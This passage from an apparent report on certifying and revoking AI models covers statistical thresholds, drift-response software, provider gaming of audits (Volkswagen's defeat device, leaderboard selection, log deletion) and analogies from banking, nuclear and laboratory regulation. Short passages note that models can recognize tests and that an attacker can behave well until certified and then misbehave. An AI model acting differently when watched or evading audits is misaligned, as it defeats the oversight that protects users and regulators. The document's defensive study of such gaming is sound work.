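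A count between 63 and 98 is inconclusive. The certifier should then start the diagnosis and keep adding prompts under a betting test, because each repeat of the 4,000-prompt test would add another chance of error. If a person has confirmed a grave failure, the certifier should suspend certification before starting the diagnosis.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues warned that careless surveillance could produce false accusations, needless anxiety for patients and injustice to doctors. With eight false alarms a week, a certifier that published every alarm would damage most of its providers within a year. The certifier should therefore notify only the provider of an alarm, and change the public register only when it restricts or suspends the certificate. A challenge should not pause the deadlines, or every provider would have a reason to dispute every step.

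Revocation must be based on evidence collected after the last repair, because a breach by the old version does not show that the repaired one is still failing. A suspension may be based on a single strong test, since the provider can undo it, but revocation needs the lifetime guarantee.

### Two systems that automate graded decisions

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents software that turns monitoring results into graded decisions about medical AI that its maker keeps retraining. The software gives each new version one of four decisions (approval, conditional approval with extra monitoring, clinical review or rejection) and separately raises an alarm if the version already in use seems unsafe.

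Afdideh and colleagues tested the software on a model that predicts sepsis, retraining it over 11 iterations, numbered 0 to 10, and checking each on the same 4,067 patients. Iterations 0 to 5 used ordinary data from one hospital, and the software approved them all. The researchers designed the other five to trigger the remaining decisions. For example, data from a second hospital led to conditional approval, and deliberately corrupted data cut the share of sepsis cases detected to 43% and led to rejection. The trial shows that the software can produce every decision, but it is little evidence of how well the software would handle drift that nobody had planned.

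The decisions were also inconsistent, which would give a provider that lost its certificate under such rules strong grounds for appeal. Iteration 7 went to clinical review because it detected 70.2% of cases, 2.1 percentage points below the first approved version, and the rule allowed a fall of only 1.5. Iteration 8 detected even fewer, 69.7%, but was approved. Its incoming data also had the maximum drift score, 1.00. That score set off the alarm about the version in use, but it didn't count against the new version because only scores from 0.30 to 0.70 led to conditional approval.

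In a second trial, on brain scans, the system rejected the last five of 12 versions because they scored below the best one it had released. The first rejected version scored 0.723 on 200 scans, compared with 0.742 for the best one, a gap that may well be noise. Rejecting it did little harm because the better version stayed in service, but suspending a certificate over such a gap could do more harm.

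Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe Drift2Act, which chooses what to do after signs of drift. It obtains correct answers for a small random sample of recent cases and calculates

*U* = error rate in the sample + margin for sampling error,

with a margin that stays valid however often the operator looks. If *U* is within the permitted error rate, the system makes only cheap corrections, such as recalibrating the model's confidence. If *U* is above it, the system passes cases to people and moves on to rollback or retraining, with a compulsory wait before it can repeat either. On three streams of data (tissue images, pictures in changing styles and a synthetic one), it kept violations of the error limit near zero at moderate cost. It did better than monitoring that only raised alarms and than retraining on a schedule.

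But a high *U* means only that the operator has not proved the model safe. In the running example, the operator can't prove that a model at 1% is safe in about three weeks out of ten. An operator can pass some work to people in those weeks and resume on Monday, but a certifier that suspended the certificate would be punishing the provider for a small sample. Both systems also belong to the organization that runs the model, which can overrule its own software without a hearing. Their rules could help a certifier decide on a temporary restriction, but they fall far short of what a revocation requires.

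### Why reinstatement should be harder than avoiding suspension

Under the eight steps, the certifier has to show that a model's failure rate is above 2% to suspend it, which takes at least 99 failures in 4,000, and the provider has to show that the rate is below 2% to have it reinstated, which takes 62 or fewer. A count from 63 to 98 leaves the certificate's status unchanged. This gap keeps a model near the limit from changing status too often. If the certifier instead suspended a model at 20 failures and reinstated it at 19, a model at the 2% limit would change status in about half of all weeks, and customers could not plan around that.

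A suspended model also deserves more suspicion than one that has never failed. Suppose half of all repairs don't work and leave the model's failure rate at the 2% limit. If the certifier reinstated models that had 19 or fewer failures in an ordinary weekly test, 32% of the reinstated models would still be at the limit. With the 4,000-prompt test, only 2% of reinstated models would be.

The stricter test will sometimes keep out a model that the certificate allows. A model at 1.5% would fail it 37% of the time, but only about 3% of the time if the test used 10,000 prompts and a matching threshold. The provider should be able to pay for the larger test but not repeat the smaller one at will, because a model still at 2% would have a 19% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

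A repair can also damage something else, such as the model's answers to harmless requests. Srivastava proposes listing what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the results that depend on the changed part. That would spare the provider a full recertification after a small fix. But as Brecker and colleagues' interviewees described, assessors often can't tell which parts a change has affected. A sensible compromise is to run the 4,000-prompt test on the failed property and any others the repair could plausibly have affected, and an ordinary weekly test on the rest.

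### People and firms that depend on the model

The least disruptive remedy is usually to go back to the last certified version, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, because customers keep a working service. The certifier can then use an identity test and a short behavioral test to check that the old version is back.

Rollback has limits, though. Providers often retire old versions within about a year, so the certificate should require the provider to keep the last certified version ready to run. Rolling back also won't help if the fault is in the servers, or if the world has changed and the old version would now fail too. In AEGIS, one combination of outputs represents the worst case, in which the version in use sets off the alarm and the system has rejected the replacement. The certifier then has to limit what the model may do.

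Partial withdrawal does this by removing approval for one use, such as medical advice, and leaving the others, so a clinic may lose its assistant while a software company is unaffected. It works only if the failures are confined to that use and the provider can block it.

The certifier can also phase in a withdrawal, for example by barring new customers at once and giving existing ones 30 days to switch. If the failure rate has risen from 1% to 3% and the model receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, it could give up to 600 additional harmful answers in those 30 days. That may be acceptable if the answers are insults and a hasty switch would leave hospitals without a system they use every day. The certifier should allow no delay if the answers help with weapons.

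A model with enough dependents may become too costly to revoke. The cost-based threshold described earlier assumed that revoking a drifted model's certificate costs nothing, but customers have to replace the model whether or not it has drifted. If *D* is the cost to them, revoking is worthwhile only when

*P* > (*C*(false) + *D*) / (*C*(false) + *C*(missed)).

With $10 million for a wrongful revocation and $30 million for missed drift, the threshold is 25% when *D* is zero and 60% when *D* is $14 million. Once *D* reaches $30 million, even certainty that the model has drifted would not justify revocation. Missed drift also costs more when more people use a model, so wide use alone doesn't rule out revocation. The danger that a drifted model will be too costly to revoke is greatest when customers can't easily replace it and its failures do moderate harm to each of many people.

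Providers would notice this, and the largest would have the least to fear from a certifier. The certifier therefore has to keep *D* small before anything goes wrong. It could certify a model for critical uses only if there is a tested fallback, such as a second certified model or a manual procedure, and require customers to run on that fallback for one day each year.

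## How providers can game the thresholds and what limits it

A chart or a betting test is useful only if the scores describe what ordinary users get. A suspension may cost a provider millions of dollars, and if the model is hard to repair, raising the score may be cheaper than improving the behavior. One way to raise the score is to serve testers better than other users. The best-documented example of this comes from the car industry.

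### The Volkswagen defeat device

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people in charge realized that they could not both meet the limits and attract enough customers, so they decided to use software to cheat on the emissions test.

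Volkswagen's software could recognize the official emissions test because the test was always the same. The car stood on a dynamometer, a set of laboratory rollers, and followed a published schedule of speeds. The software detected the test from inputs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them in ordinary driving, when the car emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed.

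Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and another 5 to 20 times, yet both were below the limit on the standard test in a state laboratory. The third car met the standard everywhere except on hilly rural roads, which showed that compliance was possible in most conditions. Three cars were too few to show how widespread the problem was, but the results gave regulators a discrepancy to investigate. The project was also cheap, with an award to the university of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

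For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical problems in the data and presentations they gave regulators. They also distributed an update that made the software better at recognizing tests, and told regulators it improved durability and emissions. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted the truth in September 2015, after federal and state regulators had demanded an explanation.

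In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The total was about $20 billion for some 590,000 American cars, or about $34,000 per car. Volkswagen also had to test its cars on the road with the kind of equipment that had exposed it. European governments were much milder. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) found that no member state had penalized a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules, although some used other laws. Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi paid €1.8 billion in Germany, while the Dutch fine was €450,000.

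From 2017, Europe required new diesel models to pass emissions tests on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The on-road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", which allows for the lower accuracy of portable instruments. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the rules, lists factors of 2.1 at first, then 1.43 and now 1.10. For a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, the on-road limits are therefore 168, 114 and 88 mg/km. Cars must also stay within the limits for five years or 100,000 km of use. Every year, approval authorities must check cars already in use, and independent parties can run officially recognized tests, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*.

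By November 2018, 463 diesel models sold in Germany had met the 168 mg/km limit. Cars built to the two previous standards averaged around 800 and 450 mg/km on the road. The auditors warn that manufacturers may now optimize for the on-road test, which does not cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7 °C.

A certifier can check whether a provider treats known testers differently by also testing through an ordinary customer account. Suppose a provider serves known testers a model with a 1% failure rate and everyone else a model with a 3% rate. If the certifier sends 1,000 prompts through each type of account, it should see about 10 failures from the tester account and 30 from the customer account. That gap is more than three standard errors, and chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand comparisons.

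### Audits that a provider can recognize

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent example involving Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scam ads, even though Meta had not systematically filtered them out.

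A provider can change an audit's result by altering very few answers. Godinot and colleagues consider a fairness audit that compares how often a model decides in favor of each of two groups. With 200 people in each group, one altered decision moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so a provider can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by altering two of the 400 answers. In the running example, a provider would have to alter about 20 of 1,000 answers to make a 3% failure rate look like 1%.

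Their remedy is to make the provider answer a larger set of questions, say 2,000, and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which ones it has read. A few of the 400 are check questions whose real answers the auditor already has, for example from the public service. If the provider alters *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* check questions, each with a probability *q* of going unrecognized, the chance of catching the provider is

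1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

With five check questions and *q* = 0.8, a provider that alters two of 400 answers has a 2% risk of detection. Under the new method, the provider can be 95% sure of passing if it alters 220 of the 2,000 answers, but its risk of detection rises to 37%.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because 220 alterations are enough to pass but may not be necessary. By a normal approximation, about 84 would be enough if each group gets favorable decisions half the time, and the risk of detection would then be about 16%, still eight times the original risk. In trials on data about credit, criminal justice and hate speech, the method often doubled the chance of detection. On the hate speech data, that chance stayed very low even with 50 check questions, because the smallest language group made up only 8% of the set.

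The method hides which answers matter, but the provider knows that an audit is under way and could answer all 2,000 questions with a safer model. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one interface cannot detect manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold, so passing such an audit does not show that the service itself meets the threshold. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) adds that manipulation is easier when the provider receives every query before answering any. A certifier should therefore use more than one interface and spread its prompts over time.

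Models can sometimes recognize tests, according to a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues cited in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026). This makes a good score weaker evidence about ordinary use, even if the provider is honest, so the certifier has to make test conversations resemble real ones.

An attacker can also behave well until certified and then misbehave. Singh proves that no test before certification, however strict, can exclude such an attacker. In one simulation, continued monitoring with permanent revocation cut security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, though the system also completed fewer tasks.

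### Inflated references and fresh starts

A provider can also gain by looking worse at certification. When European carmakers moved to a new laboratory test for carbon dioxide, regulators planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from the new results, so high starting values would make the targets easier to meet. The European Court of Auditors reports that across 114 vehicles, manufacturers declared values that were on average about 4.5% above the measured ones, and up to 15% above. If the starting value is 4.5% too high, a required cut of 15% becomes a real cut of about 11%. Müller (2018) reports that manufacturers denied any trickery. The European Commission decided to calculate the starting point from measured values and to tighten the test conditions.

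Inflated variation would also help a provider. If the standard deviation of weekly scores seems to be 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.31, a three-sigma chart raises its alarm at 24 failures instead of 20. The weekly chance of catching a model at the 2% limit then falls from 53% to 21%. The certifier should therefore widen the limits only for extra variation that it has measured and explained. It can also remeasure the spread during the first months of use and let the limits narrow, but not widen. Keeping the reference fixed between recertifications stops a provider from letting the model decline slowly while the reference moves with it.

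Renaming a model can restart its record. For a true failure rate of 2.5%, the betting test needs about eight weeks to reach a wealth of 100. If the certifier discarded its evidence whenever the name changed, a provider that released a new version every six weeks might never let the test get that far. The certifier should therefore keep one running total for the service, even when the model's name changes. The test's guarantee allows this, because it does not depend on which version answered each prompt. The total should reset only after the certifier has confirmed a repair. A cheap identity test, like the one Chauvin and colleagues ran hourly, can help show whether a "new" model is the old one.

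### Selecting the best of many entries

Some providers test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that providers did not have to publish every score.

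Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions can raise a provider's score even when the versions are identical. The researchers entered one model twice, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' margins of error overlap. They do, but a provider that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the error. If the margin of about 21 points is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical entries would score a little over 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that it disappears as new votes arrive. The two estimates are compatible because more votes reduce the error in each score.

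LMArena's objection to the researchers' simulation is stronger. The simulated gains depended on a spread of quality that the researchers chose, and the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that every provider may submit several versions. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Still, LMArena accepted part of the criticism. If a provider tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in.

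A provider could use the same selection to game certification. Proving compliance with the 2% limit requires 11 failures or fewer in 1,000 prompts, and a model exactly at the limit has about a 2% chance of achieving that. If a provider could test 27 such models and submit only the best result, its chance of getting one through would exceed 40%. The certifier should register every attempt before testing, keep failed attempts on the record and retest the best-scoring model on new prompts.

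A provider may also train a model for the test. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark meant to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live site. Still, a score can clearly rise without a general improvement. A certifier can check for this by holding back some families of prompts. If a model does well on the families already in use and badly on those held back, the provider has probably improved only what the certifier was already measuring.

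### Close margins, missing logs and lenient certifiers

A provider may save money by keeping a model just inside the limit. The certificate permits a true failure rate of 1.9%, but a model at that rate would reach the 20 failures that trigger an alarm in about 44% of weeks, or some 23 times a year. A model at 1% would trigger an alarm about once every six years. If the provider pays for the confirmation tests, it has a reason to keep a wider margin. The certifier should not raise the limit to allow for its own measurement error, since the provider can use that allowance to perform worse. Europe's conformity factors for vehicle emissions had this weakness, and regulators lowered them as the instruments improved.

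Logs of real conversations can reveal failures that tests miss, but the provider usually controls the logs. Godinot and colleagues mention companies that repeatedly delayed promised access to data, or supplied data whose errors undermined published research. Suppose a log contains 10,000 responses to harmful requests, of which 300 are failures. Deleting 200 of the failures would reduce the apparent failure rate from 3% to about 1% while removing only 2% of the records.

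The certifier can check whether failures it obtained through ordinary accounts appear in the log. If the provider has removed two thirds of all failures without knowing which are the certifier's, the chance that five of the certifier's failures all remain is about 0.4%. The provider should also deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body, so that later edits can be detected. Gaps in the log should count against the provider, as they do under some rules for missing emissions data.

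Where several certifiers compete, a provider can choose the most lenient. European carmakers can do this because an approval from one national authority is valid in every member state. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had made no checks for defeat devices. Under the reformed rules, the Commission can review the authorities' work, test cars itself, withdraw approvals and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. According to a European Parliament summary, testing bodies can also be penalized for falsifying results. For AI models, certifiers could share a register of refusals and suspensions, and an outside body could retest a random sample of each certifier's models.

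### When gaming does not pay

Let *G* be the provider's gain from gaming, *P* the chance that somebody detects it and *F* the penalty that follows. Gaming is worth *G* − *P* × *F* on average, so it does not pay when

*P* × *F* > *G*.

Revocation alone cannot deter a provider from gaming the tests if it would lose its certificate by being honest. Suppose losing the certificate costs $20 million. A provider that games the tests loses that money only if it is caught, so it comes out ahead unless detection is certain. The certifier therefore needs a further penalty, either in its contract with the provider or in law.

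The table adds one safeguard at a time for a provider that would gain $20 million by gaming the thresholds. The penalty starts at $50 million: a $30 million fine plus the loss of a certificate worth $20 million. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the routes to detection are independent.

| Safeguard added | Chance that it exposes gaming | Combined chance | Penalty | Expected penalty |
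|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared tests and outside complaints | 5% | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Hidden sampling | 10% | 15% | $50 million | $7 million |
| Ordinary customer accounts | 25% | 36% | $50 million | $18 million |
| Access to logs | 15% | 45% | $50 million | $23 million |
| Whistleblower protection | 10% | 51% | $50 million | $25 million |
| Separate $50 million penalty for concealment | none | 51% | $100 million | $51 million |

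Gaming becomes unprofitable once the certifier has access to the logs. If the gain were $40 million, only the safeguards in the last row would deter gaming. The combined chance of detection would be lower if one weakness defeated several safeguards, for example if all the certifier's accounts used the same payment card and the provider recognized it.

Whistleblowers matter because employees often know about gaming before anyone outside the company does. At Volkswagen, employees objected to the project at a meeting years before the road tests, and the manager in charge authorized it to continue.

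A penalty for concealment also affects what a provider does when it discovers drift by itself. Suppose that reporting the drift costs the provider *B*, while hiding it costs *B* plus a concealment penalty *K*, but only if somebody finds out. Reporting is cheaper when *P*(*B* + *K*) > *B*, which means

*K* > *B*(1 − *P*)/*P*.

If reporting costs $10 million and the chance of detection is 51%, a concealment penalty of just under $10 million is enough to make hiding more expensive on average. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. Without a concealment penalty, hiding is cheaper on average unless detection is certain.

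Even a very large penalty may not deter people who think detection is unlikely or far off. Volkswagen's first cars with emissions-cheating software were from model year 2009, and its main American settlements came in 2016 and 2017. Executives who expect to leave before a penalty is imposed may give it little weight. The certifier usually gains more from checking frequently than from raising an already large fine.

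### Public rules and secret prompts

The main argument for publishing thresholds is fairness. A provider should know what it must achieve before it invests in a model, and an appeal panel needs a rule to judge the certifier by. Publication also makes it harder for a certifier to relax the rule for a large customer. Thresholds do get challenged in court, where a secret one would be much harder to defend. In 2018, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had lacked the authority to introduce the conformity factors as it did.

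A provider that does only enough to meet a published threshold, such as a true failure rate below 2%, is still doing what the certificate requires. If 2% is too harmful, the certifier can lower the limit. Keeping the threshold secret to stop providers from aiming for it would also give limited protection, because they can infer it from which models pass and fail.

Volkswagen's emissions software relied on a predictable test procedure, so a secret NOx limit would not have stopped it. This suggests publishing the limit, the tolerance, the error rates and the steps toward revocation, while keeping the prompts, accounts and test times secret. Random timing removes most of the benefit of behaving well only on expected test days. If a provider serves a model with a 1% failure rate one day a week and a model with a 3% rate on the other six, testing only on the first model's day measures a 1% failure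 rate, while testing spread randomly over the week measures about 2.7%.

Even if prompts are kept secret, a provider may recognize ones it has seen before, so the certifier needs 52,000 new prompts a year for each property. Secrecy also makes grades hard to challenge, because a provider can't contest a grade without seeing the prompt and answer behind it. The certifier can publish its rules for writing prompts, disclose retired prompts, and let an independent expert inspect the active pool under a duty of confidentiality. If a case reaches suspension, the certifier should show the provider the disputed prompts and then replace them.

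In Godinot and colleagues' method, both sides agree on a large set of questions and only the selection stays secret, so the provider can object to unfair questions before the test. This suits fairness audits that use large existing datasets. It works less well for testing how a model handles harmful requests, because a provider that has seen all 2,000 could train the model to refuse those but not similar ones.

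## Regimes that act on counted breaches

For decades, regulators in older fields have counted breaches of a limit and acted on the count. They do this for banks' risk models and, in the US, for nuclear plants, medical laboratories and power-plant chimneys. Some of these rules have been in force long enough to have a track record.

### The traffic-light test for bank risk models

A bank that trades securities has to hold capital against its possible losses. Under the rules of the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, a bank may calculate that capital with its own risk model if its supervisor approves the model. Each day the model produces a value-at-risk (VaR) figure, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Supervisors count the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year, so a correct model should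 average 2.5.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the counts into three zones. With up to four exceptions the bank is in the green zone and nothing happens. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier that turns VaR into required capital normally rises from 3 to between 3.4 and 3.85. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 4.

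If days are independent and the chance of an exception on each is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, with *p* = 1%, the chances of zero to four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. A model with only 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should. Its chances are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, so it stays green 43.9% of the time.

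The next table gives the chance of reaching each threshold within 250 days. The last row is a newer rule for single trading desks.

| Exceptions | Consequence | 99% coverage (correct) | 98% | 97% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Yellow zone | 10.8% | 56% | 87% | 99.5% |
| 10 or more | Red zone | 0.03% | 3% | 22% | 80% |
| 13 or more | Desk loses its model | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 4% | 48% |

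The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* rejects a single threshold because no row keeps both errors low. The yellow zone catches most bad models along with many good ones, so its consequence is mild and the bank can contest it. In the 1996 framework, the Committee said it had no interest in "penalising banks solely for bad luck", but it put the burden on the bank to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic.

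The surcharge roughly offsets the model's apparent shortfall in coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the loss at the 99th percentile is about 1.13 times the loss at the 98th. Raising the multiplier of 3 by 13% adds about 0.4, the amount the Committee adds. The bank then holds about as much capital as a correct model would have required. A certifier could similarly require an extra output filter while it investigates, so that users are protected even if its suspicion proves right.

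Even mild consequences add up over time. If each year were a separate test, a bank with a correct model would have a 68% chance of entering the yellow zone at least once in ten years. Supervisors actually count breaches every quarter over overlapping one-year periods, which raises the chance.

The newer rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* keep the three zones, rename yellow "amber" and lower the multipliers to between 1.5 and 2. They also test each trading desk separately. A desk must switch from the bank's model to a standard formula if, within 12 months, its losses exceed the 99% figure more than 12 times or the lower 97.5% figure 30 times. The wording leaves unclear whether the 30th or the 31st loss above the 97.5% figure ends the approval, an ambiguity that a certificate should avoid.

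Both desk thresholds are 4.8 times the number of exceptions expected from a correct model. A sound desk almost never fails them, which matters when a bank has dozens of desks. But they are very lenient toward bad models. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% figure five times as often as they should would pass the 99% test about half the time.

A second test compares the daily profits and losses that a desk's risk model produces with those from the bank's own valuation of the same positions. A desk can no longer use its model if the rank correlation between the two falls below 0.70. To use it again, the desk needs a correlation above 0.80 and an acceptable count of exceptions over the past 12 months. A limit on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets of results works the same way. The gap between the thresholds for losing and regaining the model serves the same purpose as the gap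 between those for suspending and reinstating a certified model.

### What happened to the count in March 2020

The arithmetic above assumes that daily results are independent. That assumption failed when markets crashed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine systemically important US banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. A correct model should average about 0.6 per quarter.

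Abboud and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, tested whether better models would have had fewer exceptions. They ran standard forecasting models on a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best had 6 exceptions in the quarter and the worst had 11. The banks' models therefore did about as well as the best benchmarks, even though the banks' portfolios were much more complicated. Abboud and colleagues attribute the exceptions mainly to the market rather than the models.

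That is probably right, although the comparison may make the banks' models look better than they were. Abboud and colleagues note that banks tend to set their VaR figures cautiously, and a cautious model should have had fewer exceptions than an ordinary benchmark. They also cite evidence that the banks' desk-level models were slow to take in new data, a fault a bank can correct.

US regulators first let banks cap their multipliers at their December 31, 2019 level until the end of September 2020. This spared the banks about $3.3 billion in extra capital, or 9% of the total that would otherwise have applied. The regulators feared that banks forced to find more capital during a crash would stop trading and lending when the economy needed them to continue. They then collected data on individual exceptions and excluded all those from March 6 to 27. Exceptions outside those dates still counted,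 because they generally came from month-end valuation adjustments or risks specific to one bank.

Other authorities chose different remedies. The Bank of England announced a temporary offset for UK firms in its *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020). According to Law360's *ECB Eases Bank Capital Measures On Market Risk*, the European Central Bank instead reduced for six months a separate multiplier that supervisors set by judgment. Risk.net's *Rewards for failure* objected that the reduction helped banks with better models least, presumably because they had a smaller surcharge to reduce.

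The Basel Committee had already warned in 1996 that a sudden change in market behavior could produce many exceptions for a single reason, and that supervisors might then treat them differently from the same number of separate failures. It wanted this exemption reserved for the most extraordinary circumstances but did not define them.

### Colors and columns at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines counts with its own inspectors' findings. Plant owners report nearly 20 performance indicators every quarter in seven areas of safety and security, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2011), an advocacy group that has followed the program since its pilot. The NRC assigns a color to each indicator and inspection finding: Green for very low safety significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high.

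The agency set the boundary between Green and White mainly from the industry's record in the mid-1990s, so that about 95% of plants would have been Green. It based the higher boundaries mostly on estimates of risk. The boundary between White and Yellow corresponds to an increase of about 1 in 100,000 in the yearly chance of reactor core damage, and the boundary between Yellow and Red to an increase of about 1 in 10,000. In control-chart terms, the lowest boundary is a control limit and the other two are specification limits.

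One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is a little under a year. It turns White above 3, Yellow above 6 and Red above 25. If a plant averages one shutdown per 7,000 hours and shutdowns occur independently, it has a 1.9% chance of turning White in that time. If its average triples, it still has a 65% chance of staying Green. Counts of events this rare cannot quickly distinguish good plants from bad ones, which is one reason the NRC also relies on inspectors.

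The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the Action Matrix, which turns the colors into a response.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the owner identified | Ordinary inspections |
| 2 | Any other White inputs | An added inspection of the owner's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow input | A broader inspection of how far the problem extends |
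| 4 | Several Yellow inputs or one Red | An in-depth inspection, written commitments and possibly an order, up to shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

NRC officials move a plant to Column 5 when they judge that its problems add up to a loss of confidence, and no set number of breaches triggers the move. The NRC's examples of grounds include repeated serious violations and a pattern of failing to fix earlier problems. The agency expects a plant to go through Column 4 and its inspection first, but does not require it.

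One good quarter does not end the added oversight either. If an indicator turns White in the second quarter and returns to Green in the third, the NRC opens a "parallel" White finding, which keeps the plant in Column 2 until it passes the added inspection. Leaving Column 4 takes longer because the owner has to carry out its written commitments and inspectors have to confirm the results. The NRC may then continue some of the extra oversight for another two years.

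Several smaller rules deal with disputes that a certifier would also face. A finding and an indicator with the same underlying cause do not count twice. A finding under appeal continues to count until the NRC changes it in writing. Officials may depart from the matrix only if the agency's top executive approves and informs the commissioners.

Until 2026, three White inputs in one area also put a plant in Column 3. The NRC staff proposed dropping this rule in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). They had reviewed 84 inspection findings above Green from 2015 to 2024, fewer than one a year for every ten reactors, and no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015. The commissioners agreed in *Staff Requirements* (2026). The *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five had voted against parts of the proposal, but it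 included other changes, and their objections may have concerned those.

The staff's evidence is weaker than it looks. No plant reached three White inputs, but this may be because the rule led owners with two to avoid a third. Under the new matrix, a plant can collect any number of White inputs and remain in Column 2. The program still counts minor problems in one other place. If inspectors link at least 20 findings to human performance within 12 months, and this recurs in three successive half-yearly reviews, the NRC opens a formal concern, which does not by itself move the plant to another column.

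The other change in 2026 was to stop counting a White finding in the matrix if the owner identified the problem, although the NRC still inspects the repair. The staff estimated that this would have applied to about 20% of White findings in the previous decade. The change is meant to reward owners for looking for problems. A certifier could likewise exclude self-reported drift from a provider's record if the repair passes a confirmation test. The exemption would need a strict definition, or providers would claim to have found problems themselves just after the certifier's alarm had flagged them. The NRC commissioners told their staff to write such a definition.

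### Test samples for medical laboratories

US medical laboratories have to test samples whose correct results they don't know. Under the federal rules (42 CFR Part 493), most regulated tests have three rounds a year with five samples each. A lab that measures blood glucose, for example, has to come within 8% or 6 mg/dL of the target value, whichever is larger, on at least four of the five samples. For blood group tests, all five results have to be correct. A lab that fails to return its results normally scores zero.

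A lab that fails one round must find and correct the cause. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful performance, and the regulator can then limit, suspend or revoke the lab's certificate, or stop public insurance payments for the test. The first time this happens, the regulator may order training or technical help instead, unless patients are in immediate danger, the lab has not shown that it is correcting the problem, or its record is poor. A lab whose certificate has been limited or suspended must wait at least six months and pass two rounds in a row before it can resume the test.

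A good lab that gets 5% of samples wrong, independently of one another, would fail 2.3% of rounds. By the two-of-three arithmetic given earlier, it would be wrongly exposed to sanctions about once in 345 years for any one test, or about once in 11 or 12 years if it offers 30 tests. But the rule is slow to detect poor labs. A lab that gets 20% of samples wrong would fail 26% of rounds and go four years on average before being exposed to sanctions.

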